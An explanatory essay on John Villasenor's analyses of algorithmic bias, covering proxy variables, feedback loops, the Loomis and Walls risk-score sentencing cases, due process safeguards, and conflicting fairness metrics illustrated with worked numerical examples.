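# John Villasenor on algorithmic bias: the technical and legal difficulties

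## The 2019 article and its four challenges

Algorithmic bias means unjustified differences in how an algorithm treats groups of people, or in the results it gives them. John Villasenor writes about it as an engineer and a legal scholar. UCLA Law's page *John Villasenor* lists him as a professor of electrical engineering, law, public policy and management at the University of California, Los Angeles, and as a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

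By 2019, algorithmic bias had drawn attention from newspapers, courts and Congress. *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) traces part of this attention to 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. In April 2019, three members of Congress introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act, a sign of growing concern that AI magnifies human bias (Fortune, 2019). Villasenor's short article *Artificial intelligence and bias* (Brookings, 2019) names four challenges: bias built into data, bias that arises inside the AI system, teaching AI human rules, and evaluating suspected bias.

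An algorithm is a sequence of steps towards a goal, such as adding two numbers or, far more complex, turning an MRI machine's signals into images. Villasenor and Foggo count neither example as AI, because neither improves with use. They reserve "AI" for algorithms that learn from data. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination in a given setting. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of such a trait, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. Disparate impact can be unlawful without any intent to discriminate. The 2019 article contains no formula for bias, but Villasenor took up such formulas in later work.

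### Bias built into data

Villasenor's first challenge is that leaving race off a sentencing algorithm's list of inputs may do little to keep race out of the algorithm. Other inputs can be proxies, which seem neutral but carry information about a protected characteristic. The number of prior arrests is a proxy for race because police target African Americans disproportionately.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each contain 200 offenders. Police patrol the first group's streets more heavily and arrest 100 of its offenders, compared with 50 in the second group. The offending rate is 20 percent in both groups, but the arrest rate is 10 percent in the first and 5 percent in the second, so anyone working from arrest records will conclude that the first group is twice as risky.

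Everyone arrested in this example did offend, but more offenders escaped a record in the second group, which was less heavily policed. Among people with clean records, about 11 percent are offenders in the first group (100 of 900) and about 16 percent in the second (150 of 950). A score that treats a clean record as a sign of low risk will therefore make the second group look less risky than it is. Checking the score against later arrests will not expose the error if the police keep patrolling as before.

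How far police data depart from people's actual conduct is an empirical question. Villasenor says there is plenty of evidence of disproportionate targeting but gives no figure. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on fairness, also points to doubts about the accuracy of the police records that crime-forecasting systems learn from. The size of the distortion matters because prior arrests presumably carry some real information about conduct, which a court loses if it discards them.

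Credit and pay work the same way. Lenders judge creditworthiness partly by employment history and past access to credit, and race has a major effect on both. An employer that sets starting pay from salary history can carry an earlier employer's sexism forward. In another invented example, a woman earned $90,000 in a job that paid a man $100,000. If a new employer offers each of them 10 percent more, the gap grows from $10,000 to $11,000, even though the calculation doesn't use sex.

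These examples all involve biased inputs, but a health care case that made news in 2019 shows that bias can also come from the choice of what to predict. At a Brookings event that October, *Ways to Mitigate Artificial Intelligence Problems*, the sociologist Nicol Turner Lee described an algorithm whose risk scores kept many chronically ill Black patients out of a programme of extra care. Genie Barton, who had co-written a paper with Turner Lee, explained the cause from the audience. The algorithm used health care spending to measure how sick patients were, and Black patients spent less. At a later Brookings event, *Could Rating Systems Encourage Responsible AI?* (2020), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University said that Black patients made up 17 percent of those the algorithm recommended for care, compared with 45 percent under an unbiased version. Villasenor's examples suggest searching for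 suspicious inputs, but such a search could easily have missed this fault, which was in what the algorithm predicted.

Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, calls it "algorithmic exclusion" when a system lacks enough data on a person to return an output. For instance, a credit algorithm that requires five years of formal income history will fail to evaluate someone who has worked informally. Partial gaps in the data also cause harm. US credit scores have traditionally reflected mortgage payments but not rent, and in 2023 Black households occupied 8 percent of owner-occupied homes and 19 percent of rented ones. An audit that compares approval rates by race will miss applicants who never receive a decision.

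Statisticians have methods for filling in missing values, but Tucker's earlier research with colleagues found that many real systems return no prediction instead. Collecting more data has drawbacks. One service charges tenants $5 a month to report their rent, and Tucker accepts that a missing record can protect people when a system's purpose is to find and exclude them, as in immigration enforcement. Still, exclusion caused by missing data adds to Villasenor's first challenge, because removing every biased record from a lender's files does not help a person who has no records.

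### Bias that arises inside the system

Villasenor's second challenge is bias that emerges as a system operates. He writes that AI algorithms are by definition "not static". With experience, they draw on more kinds of data, process them in more complicated ways, and, without a programmer changing the code, alter their own behaviour in ways that sometimes introduce bias.

Villasenor's example is software that approves mortgages in two nearby neighbourhoods, one middle-income and one lower-income, over years of rising house prices. In an illustration with numbers that are not his, the software approves 60 percent of applicants from the middle-income neighbourhood and 30 percent from the lower-income one. Each successful applicant buys a $300,000 home, which rises in value by 5 percent a year for five years, a total gain of about $82,900. The average gain per applicant, counting those who got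 no loan, is about $49,700 in the middle-income neighbourhood and about $24,900 in the lower-income one. When residents next apply, those of the middle-income neighbourhood have more wealth to show the lender, and the difference in approvals can widen again.

The software does not need to learn for this arithmetic to hold. A rule that a bank wrote on a card decades ago and never revised would produce the same gap as applicants' wealth changed. The example shows a feedback loop rather than self-modification. Decisions change people's circumstances, and the changed circumstances become the inputs to later decisions.

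Villasenor partly concedes this when he remarks that similar things have long happened without AI. On his account, AI adds opacity, because an algorithm may become so complex that even an expert cannot tell whether it amounts to redlining, the unlawful practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. That is a fair worry, but it concerns how to detect bias rather than where bias comes from.

The challenge would apply if the lender retrained its software every year on its own repayment records. The lender never sees whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so its records would contain many good loans from the middle-income neighbourhood and few from the other. The retrained software may then start to mark applicants down for their address, adding a harm that a fixed rule would not have caused.

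"By definition" is too strong, because a model can do all its learning before anyone uses it. In December 2025, Tucker described many algorithms as working in two steps, in which developers train a model on existing data and the model then applies what it has learned to new individuals. Tucker also calls such systems "not static", but means that they take in new information about each person, not that they rewrite themselves. Large language models typically keep the same learned parameters until the developer releases a new version, while systems that rank advertisements may retrain often. Villasenor and Foggo reported in 2020 that, as far as they knew, algorithms that adapt in the field were not yet widely used in criminal risk assessment, though they were sure companies would sell them.

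Test results for a fixed model stay valid until the developer replaces the model or the population changes, but a model that alters itself can stop matching its test results within a week of passing.

In *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, a Brookings paper of October 2019, Villasenor argues that the maker is responsible for such drift. His example is a tool for reading MRI scans that gets better with experience at spotting some abnormalities and significantly worse at spotting others. He says the maker cannot blame the algorithm, because the maker marketed the ability to learn as a benefit, priced the product accordingly, and should bear the risk too. The maker also generally cannot blame the data, since it should have anticipated what users would feed the system. He allows a possible exception for deliberate sabotage.

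### Teaching AI human rules

The third challenge is that treating men and women differently is unlawful in some contexts and lawful in others, a problem better data would not solve. A company that put women on a lower pay scale than men would break the law, but an insurer that charges male and female drivers different rates does something "perfectly normal (and lawful)", Villasenor writes, because accident rates differ between the sexes.

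Part of the difference is that an insurance premium covers future claims, which nobody can observe yet, so insurers price by group averages. Pay is for work, which an employer can observe. Villasenor's next example shows that this isn't the whole explanation. If drivers of one religion had fewer accidents, the correlation would be just as useful to an insurer, but using it would still be unacceptable. People have to supply that rule because accident data doesn't contain it.

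Villasenor suggests, as a partial remedy, that developers impose constraints in advance that are specific to each application. One weakness, which follows from his first challenge, is that banning an input leaves its proxies in place. Another is that companies reuse models. If a developer trains a model on car insurance records and lets it use sex and age, and a second company later builds a hiring tool on that model, the tool may inherit patterns tied to sex and age, and the second company may not know. Frida Polli, whose company pymetrics made hiring algorithms, said at the 2020 Brookings event that some best practices among machine learning experts are illegal in employment.

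At the October 2019 event, Villasenor considered a user who applies an algorithm meant for MRI images to CT images and misses a diagnosis. He saw no real products liability claim in that case. His view is reasonable when a hospital ignores the label, but it is less helpful for assigning responsibility when an algorithm has moved to a new use and, as he acknowledges, people may not know it has.

One of the legal examples, about car insurance, was wrong in Villasenor's own state in the year the article appeared. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) reported that California banned the use of gender in setting car insurance rates from 1 January 2019. Insurance Journal's *California Prohibits Auto Insurers From Considering Gender When Setting Prices* (2019) listed six other states that then had a ban: Hawaii, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The justification from accident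 rates is also weaker than it seems. Pew Charitable Trusts cited studies from 2017 and 2018 in which women over 25, particularly those between 40 and 60, often paid more than men who matched them on every other rating factor, which a higher accident rate among men would not explain.

The European Union had gone further some years before. A 2004 directive barred insurers from letting sex affect individual premiums, but it let member states make an exception where sex was "a determining factor" according to accurate actuarial data, in the words of a case summary by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency. That is essentially Villasenor's justification. In the Test-Achats ruling of March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. In a country that had used the exception, a lawful pricing model could therefore become unlawful for new contracts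 on that date without any change to its code. Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, calls the ruling a sharp turn away from the traditional view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial science supports.

The rules on age are even more complicated. Villasenor says that considering age is acceptable in life and car insurance but unlawful in hiring and mortgage lending. US credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by age, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, permits a statistically sound credit-scoring system to use an applicant's age, provided that age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. A developer who coded "never use age in lending" would therefore be applying a stricter rule than the law requires.

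None of this weakens the general argument. Villasenor, an engineer who teaches law, stated the rule for car insurance too broadly, so a list of constraints in software will need regular maintenance by someone who knows the jurisdiction. Sometimes there is also no agreed rule to encode. At the October 2019 event, Villasenor gave the example of using sex in scores that predict reoffending. Men reoffend at a far higher rate, so leaving sex out overstates the risk that women pose, but including it means using a protected characteristic. He thought a reasonable person could argue either side.

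### Evaluating suspected bias

Villasenor's fourth challenge is that apparent bias is hard to tell from actual bias, at least at first. This is because outsiders can often learn whether a lender approved a loan or an employer hired an applicant, but much less often what data the algorithm used and how it processed the data.

In another illustrative example, a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The lender might apply the same rule to everyone, approving 80 percent of high earners and 30 percent of low earners. If the first group has 60 high earners and the second has 20, that rule alone produces these totals. Someone who sees only the totals cannot distinguish this lender from one that directly penalizes applicants for belonging to the second group.

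Even full access may not settle the matter quickly. At the 2020 event, Villasenor said that companies keep their code secret to protect a commercial advantage, and that half a million lines of code would be hard to interpret even if they published it. Asking for a flowchart does not solve the problem, because the chart can become outdated. For example, if one person draws it in 2017, another writes the code in 2019 and leaves, and a third updates the code in 2020, the chart may no longer describe the program.

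Villasenor asks that people take every accusation seriously and that investigators work objectively, without pressure to reach a predetermined conclusion. But an objective investigator still needs to know what to look for. In the lending example, people who know all the facts about the rule could still disagree about whether it is biased, because they could disagree about whether the income test is justified. Disparate impact law exists to address neutral rules like this one.

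By 2020 Villasenor seems to have seen the gap. In an answer at that year's event, he began with the problem of what "biased" means and mentioned several competing mathematical definitions. The transcript prints the answer under MacCarthy's name, but it follows a question to "John" and is evidently Villasenor's. He said that once people agree on a measure, they might not need to open the code at all, because they could feed in many inputs and compare the outputs across groups. Polli also preferred auditing outcomes to auditing process, and added that software leaves a paper trail, which human decision-makers often do not. Polli had a product to sell, but the point is a good one, because an investigator can run the same application through a program a thousand times with one detail changed and cannot do that with a loan officer.

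### Regulation, early or late

Villasenor ends the 2019 article with a warning against "hastily-drafted, innovation-stifling new regulations". But at the October 2019 event he called for balance, arguing that oppressive oversight kills innovation and a complete lack of it could lead to significant harm. He also noted that a small company cannot assign people to a problem the way Facebook or Amazon can.

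*Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, his July 2020 Brookings paper, explains his reasoning more fully. A federal rule often takes more than a year to go from proposal to final form, while the technology changes monthly, and a law that fixes requirements around one technology can backfire when a better one arrives. He would use regulation for products such as self-driving vehicles, where failures can do serious harm to people, and for broad requirements such as transparency. For most other uses he favours soft law, meaning standards, guidelines and codes of conduct that governments do not directly enforce.

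Villasenor's fellow panellists in 2020 argued for acting sooner. MacCarthy noted that the developer of the health care algorithm had never run the analysis that would have exposed its fault, and fixed the product only after working with an outside researcher. He wanted a risk assessment before such products reach the market, and doubted that incentives would work without at least the threat of government action. Two voluntary schemes for online privacy, P3P and Do Not Track, had failed because industry did not adopt them. Polli argued that the Fair Credit Reporting Act had helped an industry grow by giving the public confidence in it.

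Congress has not rushed to legislate. Tucker notes that senators introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act in June 2025, six years after the first bill of that name. In December 2025, Tucker still described most US action on algorithmic fairness as executive orders and enforcement by federal agencies. The EU, by contrast, passed a broad AI Act in 2024, which takes effect in stages.

Villasenor's preference for existing law is also hard to reconcile with his fourth challenge. He expects products liability to adapt to AI as it did to earlier technologies. But liability arises only after harm has occurred, and someone has to notice the harm and bring a claim. An applicant rejected by a lender's software sees little beyond the refusal. Products liability, as he describes it, also deals chiefly with injury and property damage, and a refused mortgage is neither. The applicant would have to rely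 on discrimination law and would need evidence held by the lender.

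## Risk scores in criminal sentencing, 2019 to 2020

Villasenor and Virginia Foggo, a research associate at UCLA School of Law, wrote about risk assessments, scores that estimate how likely a person is to commit a further offence, in *Algorithms and sentencing*, published by Brookings in March 2019, and at greater length in their 2020 law review article. They relied on the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, meaning fair procedure, before the government takes away life, liberty or property. That guarantee gives a defendant awaiting sentence a better argument for seeing how the software works than a rejected borrower has, because there is no constitutional right to see how a private lender's software works.

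Villasenor and Foggo did not want courts to give up risk scores, which can help judges keep people who are very unlikely to reoffend out of prison. They note that by 2017, at least 18 states had adopted statewide use of risk assessments at sentencing, and Kentucky law required judges to consider the results.

### The Loomis case

After a drive-by shooting in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, in February 2013, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the dismissed charges.

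The judge also received a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe. As the Supreme Court of Wisconsin explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to compare the person with a larger group. It gives three scores from one to ten, for risk before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 previous arrests. Previous arrests can act as a proxy for race. Northpointe treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

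The report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision), and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

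On appeal, Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a secret method, that a score built on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly used his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the listed answers and use other evidence to dispute the scores, that group data could still add to what a judge knew about an individual, and that a tool that left out sex would misclassify both men and women.

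That last reply is weak, because a defendant could confirm that every answer was correct and never learn of a defect in the software. Villasenor and Foggo imagine a defect that moves people into a higher risk category if they committed a crime in a zip code ending in 3. Their example is deliberately unrealistic, but an expert witness for Loomis raised a more ordinary problem. He testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

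The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must warn them that:

- the method is secret;
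- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the tool rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often;
- nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population;
- its intended users were corrections staff, not sentencing judges.

These limits are hard to reconcile. The court barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone, but allowed them to use one to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Villasenor and Foggo found the same contradiction in guidance from the National Center for State Courts. If a low-risk score can shorten a sentence, then scores affect sentences, and a defendant wrongly rated as high risk loses the benefit of an accurate score.

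Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", but it had refused a brief from Northpointe.

### The Walls case

In Kansas, John Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat. State guidelines pointed to probation, so the dispute was over how strict it should be. A different tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), rated him high risk. His lawyer objected that Walls had only nonviolent misdemeanours on his record and no drug or alcohol problem. The lawyer asked to see the whole assessment but received a cover page with scores for general areas.

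The Kansas Court of Appeals, in *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), threw out the sentence, holding that the refusal violated both a state law on disclosing presentence reports and Walls's right to due process. Kansas law allowed the stricter supervision only for people whom the LSI-R rated as moderate risk or above, so the score had clearly made a difference.

Villasenor and Foggo use the two cases to illustrate secrecy about how a tool computes a score and secrecy about what the score is. Walls's victory helps only with the second. He won access to the questions, his answers and the points for each, but he had not asked for proprietary material, and the court expressly excluded it from its order. The court also did not designate the opinion for publication, which limits its force as precedent.

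### A score that changes nothing

The Wisconsin court upheld Loomis's sentence largely because the score was "not determinative". At a hearing after the sentencing, the trial judge had said that he would have passed the same sentence without it. In the Brookings article, Villasenor and Foggo call this a troubling paradox. If a court may use a secret score only when the sentence would be the same without it, they ask, "then why use it at all?" But if the score may affect the sentence, the due process question remains.

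One reply is that corroboration has value. The trial judge said that the score reinforced what he had already concluded from Loomis's record, and people often want a second opinion even when it agrees with the first. The paradox also overstates the ruling a little, because the court allowed judges to treat a score as one relevant factor among many. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that they could "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

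But the reply doesn't fix the court's reasoning. Suppose a judge refuses probation to anyone who seems more than 50 percent likely to reoffend, and estimates one defendant's risk at 70 percent from the record alone. A high score would raise the estimate to 80 percent, and a low score would lower it to 45 percent. After seeing a high score, the judge can truthfully say that the sentence would have been the same with no score. But a low score would have led to probation, so if the high score was a mistake, the defendant was denied probation because of it.

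The right comparison is therefore with the sentence Loomis would have received with an accurate score, not with no score. He might still have lost on that test, since his record and the seriousness of the case may have ruled out probation whatever score COMPAS produced. The trial judge's statement does not settle the matter, because it addressed only what would have happened without a score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as the federal government had advised. The government conceded that risk scores raised new constitutional questions but argued that this case was a poor one for answering them, because the sentence would have been the same.

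### What a defendant may see

Defendants have long had a right not to be sentenced on materially false information, but their right to inspect the information used to sentence them is less secure. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that a judge had based partly on confidential pages of a report. In cases without a death sentence, federal appeals courts have let judges withhold a probation officer's recommendation, as long as the defendant sees the facts behind it.

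A risk assessment's inputs are facts, but its score looks more like a recommendation. In 2019 the Michigan Court of Appeals compared COMPAS results to the opinions that probation officers routinely give. Villasenor and Foggo concede that existing cases may give defendants little or no right to see recommendations, but they argue that withholding the inputs, the algorithm or the score violates due process because it keeps the defendant from finding a flaw that overstates the risk. Their argument is more about what the law should require than what it required at the time.

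Their 2020 article proposes three principles (auditability, transparency and consistency), designed mainly for software that changes itself. In their example, a tool monitors arrest records across the country and adjusts its formula whenever it finds a new pattern. By the time a defendant challenges a score, the formula that produced it may no longer exist. They acknowledged that such tools were not yet in wide use. But auditability and transparency are just as useful for a fixed tool such as COMPAS, whose formula Northpointe could have disclosed at any time.

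### Auditability

Auditability means storing everything needed to rerun an assessment and get the same result. Each time a court uses the tool, someone must save the version of the algorithm it used, the defendant's personal data, and the general data it drew on, such as reoffending rates for similar crimes.

Villasenor and Foggo estimate that storing 100 inputs of 40 bytes each would take 4,000 bytes per assessment. At that rate, the four-terabyte disk they found on sale for $94.99 could hold the data for a billion assessments. The estimate leaves out the algorithm, which would need more space, but if the tool rarely changes, a court could keep one copy of each version. The vendor could hold the archive, or the court could attach it, encrypted, to the presentence report.

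Storing the code does not make it understandable, especially if other software wrote it. Villasenor and Foggo reply that many risk tools will not be that complex, that a partial understanding may be enough to settle a particular complaint, and that people can use other algorithms to analyse the code. They were "cautiously optimistic" about the near future. That optimism seems fair for a tool with a few dozen inputs, but much less so for a large neural network. An expert could rerun the network's assessment exactly and still be unable to explain the score, though a stored copy would let the expert test how the score responds to each input.

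### Transparency

Transparency gives the defendant access to the stored material. Because vendors have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods from competitors, Villasenor and Foggo propose protective orders rather than public disclosure. Under these orders, a court compels vendors to disclose the material but restricts who may see it and how. In patent cases, experts often inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a dedicated room at a law firm, sometimes with a staff member posted next door.

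Few criminal defendants could pay for that. Villasenor and Foggo suggest that civil rights organisations could cover the cost, since a successful challenge would help everyone whom the same tool had scored. This is the weakest part of the proposal. A constitutional right is weak if it depends on a charity choosing the defendant's case, and a defendant with a short sentence might serve it before the experts finished their review. Courts could reduce the problem by paying for the experts.

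Another worry is that defendants who know the formula will game it. Villasenor and Foggo answer that designers can avoid subjective inputs, which are easier to manipulate. A defendant cannot change the number of times the police have arrested him, but COMPAS also uses an interview, in which he could give misleading answers.

Villasenor and Foggo argue that a defendant still has reason to look inside an algorithm that experts have certified as fair, because the experts may have missed something and the certificate can go out of date if the software changes itself.

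### Consistency

Consistency means that a tool should not give materially different scores to defendants with substantially identical profiles just because it assessed them at different times. Villasenor and Foggo imagine two defendants with the same inputs, one scored in March and the other in October, after the algorithm has improved. The tool rates the March defendant as high risk and the October defendant as medium risk. Villasenor and Foggo argue that the March defendant has a due process claim because an older, less accurate version overstated his risk.

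They think that after a large change to the software, such as the repair of a serious flaw, someone should check what scores the corrected version would have given earlier defendants. They do not expect courts to recalculate every old score after every small update.

The claim is harder to prove than it appears from the example. Villasenor and Foggo point out elsewhere in the article that nobody can prove a probabilistic score wrong from one person's case. If a tool rates 100 people as high risk and only five reoffend, the tool is plainly inaccurate, but a single defendant's later conduct shows very little. A lower score in October likewise does not prove that the March score was wrong. The March defendant would also need evidence that the new version predicts better.

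Richard Re, then a law professor at UCLA, raised a different objection with Villasenor, that courts dislike making exceptions for technology. Human judgments of risk have always varied, and courts have not reopened old sentences because of it. Villasenor and Foggo reply that inconsistency is much easier to detect in software, and that courts should not ignore it once it becomes glaring. Their reply explains why a remedy is practical, but not why software should be held to a stricter standard. A better reason is that a flaw in a statewide tool can affect every defendant it scores, while one judge's bad habit affects only the defendants in that judge's courtroom.

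Auditability and transparency are meant to let a defendant find out whether his own score rests on an error, which requires access to the algorithm. Consistency concerns how a tool treats defendants relative to one another, so checking it requires only a large record of inputs and scores, and vendors have less reason to object. The same record can help reveal racial discrimination.

### Weighing the safeguards

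Villasenor and Foggo argue that due process requires these safeguards by applying the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about ending disability benefits without a hearing. Under that test, a court weighs three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that existing procedures will wrongly take it away, along with the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost.

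They find that all three factors favour their principles. The private interest is liberty, or in capital cases life. An inaccurate score creates a substantial risk of a harsher sentence, and the safeguards would reduce that risk. The burden on government would be modest compared with the work of running a trial, even if vendors raised their prices slightly to cover their costs.

The first factor is hard to dispute. The second depends on the answer to the paradox, because a court that believes scores change nothing will see little risk of error and little value in preventing it. A trial is a generous standard for judging the cost of safeguards, because many cases end in pleas. Loomis and Walls both entered pleas, and a lawyer quoted in a magazine article that Villasenor and Foggo cite said that 90 to 95 percent of public defenders' clients plead guilty. Reviewing source code is expensive compared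 with a short plea hearing. Storing snapshots and records is cheap compared with either a plea hearing or a trial, so the case for auditability and consistency is stronger than the case for full inspection on demand.

### Courts and legislatures since 2020

Loomis remains a leading reference. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, an American Bar Association publication, reads it as forbidding judges to treat scores as determinative and requiring them to explicitly acknowledge the scores' limitations. MacKenzie, a retired judge writing with the prosecutor David Wallace, slightly overstates the second requirement. The majority required the written report to list the limitations, while Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

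Kansas law now protects the kind of access Walls sought. The state's statute *Presentence investigation report* closes risk assessments to the public but lets the parties and the judge see them. It does not mention the formula behind a score. The LSI-R was still the state's standard tool in December 2024, under *Rule 110B* of the Kansas Rules Relating to District Courts.

Idaho has come closest to meeting the transparency principle. Its 2019 law, which Villasenor and Foggo mention in a footnote, covers pretrial risk assessments, not those used at sentencing. MacKenzie says the law stops vendors from using trade secrets as a defence and argues that every state should follow it, which implies that many had not by spring 2026.

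The nearest equivalents to the other two principles are still recommendations. MacKenzie wants contracts that give courts audit rights and the defence access to technical material. He also wants regular accuracy tests and a duty on vendors to report substantive changes to a model. He warns that vendors often adjust their software without judges knowing, so two similar defendants could get different scores even from a tool that never updates itself. He cites no jurisdiction that requires a stored snapshot for each defendant or a review of old scores after a major correction.

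Risk assessment after sentencing is becoming more continuous. MacKenzie describes a project that analyses the behaviour and treatment of people under community supervision in real time, funded by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. MacKenzie also describes tools that use data from phones and wearable devices to detect signs of relapse. Such a tool can change its assessment of a person from one hour to the next without changing its formula. To reconstruct an alert, a court would need the stream of data behind it, which could be far larger than 4,000 bytes.

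## Measuring bias, 2020 to 2026

The argument over COMPAS concerned its error rates as well as its secrecy. The dispute over error rates began in 2016, when ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

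Northpointe replied that its scores predicted equally well for both races. Both sides could cite the same table of results, in which 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk were arrested again. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different scores.

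The two measures are easy to confuse. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45 percent of higher-risk Black defendants. But the 45 percent is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk (805 of 1,795). The error rate that ProPublica's sentence described, among defendants rated higher risk, was 37 percent for Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41 percent for white defendants.

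According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the two-year sample raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. This distorts Northpointe's measure but has little effect on ProPublica's error rates, because each rate covers only people who were rearrested or only people who were not.

### Five fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a formula that compares an algorithm's predictions or errors across groups. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo put the best-known ones into a common notation in *Fairness Metrics* (2020). For a loan, y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, ŷ is the model's prediction of y, G is the applicant's group (0 or 1), and s is a score. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo also wrote a law article in 2020, *Algorithms and Fairness*.

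- Statistical parity: the model predicts repayment for the same share of each group. P(ŷ=1 | G=0) = P(ŷ=1 | G=1).
- Equality of opportunity: people who would repay have the same chance of a favourable prediction in each group, so the true positive rates match. P(ŷ=1 | y=1, G=0) = P(ŷ=1 | y=1, G=1).
- Equalized odds: the true positive rates match, and so do the false positive rates, meaning the share of defaulters whom the model expects to repay. The second condition is P(ŷ=1 | y=0, G=0) = P(ŷ=1 | y=0, G=1).
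- Predictive parity: a favourable prediction is right equally often in each group, so precision is the same. P(y=1 | ŷ=1, G=0) = P(y=1 | ŷ=1, G=1).
- Calibration: at every score, the same share of each group repays. P(y=1 | s, G=0) = P(y=1 | s, G=1).

ProPublica objected that COMPAS failed equalized odds, and Northpointe defended it on predictive parity. "Positive" means only that the predicted event happens. A false positive therefore hurts a defendant who is wrongly predicted to be dangerous, but it gets a loan for a borrower who is wrongly predicted to repay.

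Garg and colleagues illustrate the metrics with 60 orange and 40 blue loan applicants.

| | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (predicted to repay, would repay) | 28 | 8 |
| False negatives (predicted to default, would repay) | 12 | 12 |
| True negatives (predicted to default, would default) | 12 | 16 |
| False positives (predicted to repay, would default) | 8 | 4 |
| Share predicted to repay | 0.60 | 0.30 |
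| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The model fails statistical parity, equality of opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. (The paper's text prints the two false positive rates in reverse order, but its counts give the values shown here.) Blue applicants who would repay are much less likely to be approved than orange applicants who would, which suggests that the model is too strict with blue applicants. But approved blue applicants default more often than approved orange ones, which suggests that it is too lenient with them.

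### Why the metrics conflict

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome actually occurs. In the loan example it is 40 out of 60 for the orange group and 20 out of 40 for the blue group. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for precision. Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of positive predictions, so

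PPV = TPR × p / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)].

Dividing PPV by 1 − PPV gives a simpler form:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

A predictor's positive predictive value (PPV) depends on its true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) and the group's base rate, p: PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p). Equalized odds makes TPR / FPR the same in both groups, and predictive parity makes PPV the same. If both hold, p / (1 − p) must also be the same, so an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both when base rates differ.

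Garg and colleagues reach this result by a longer route and make an exception only for perfect prediction. The exception should also include any model that makes no false positives, even if it turns away many people who would have repaid, because the argument divides by the false positive rate. A lender that approved only applicants who were almost certain to repay might come close to having no false positives.

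In ProPublica's Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again. If COMPAS had made errors about white defendants at the same rates as it did about Black defendants, only 51 percent of the white defendants it rated higher risk would have been arrested again, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants with that rating. Northpointe therefore could not have met ProPublica's demand for equal error rates without giving up its defence that higher-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups.

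Some pairs of metrics can be satisfied together, but with a drawback. Statistical parity and predictive parity are compatible if the groups' true positive rates are inversely proportional to their base rates. For example, the lender could approve half of each group, 30 orange and 20 blue applicants, with 80 percent of each repaying. It would then approve 24 of the 40 orange applicants who would repay but 16 of the 20 blue ones, so reliable orange applicants would be less likely to get a loan than reliable blue applicants. If the base rates were 80 and 10 percent, the lender could approve at most one in eight of the reliable applicants in the first group.

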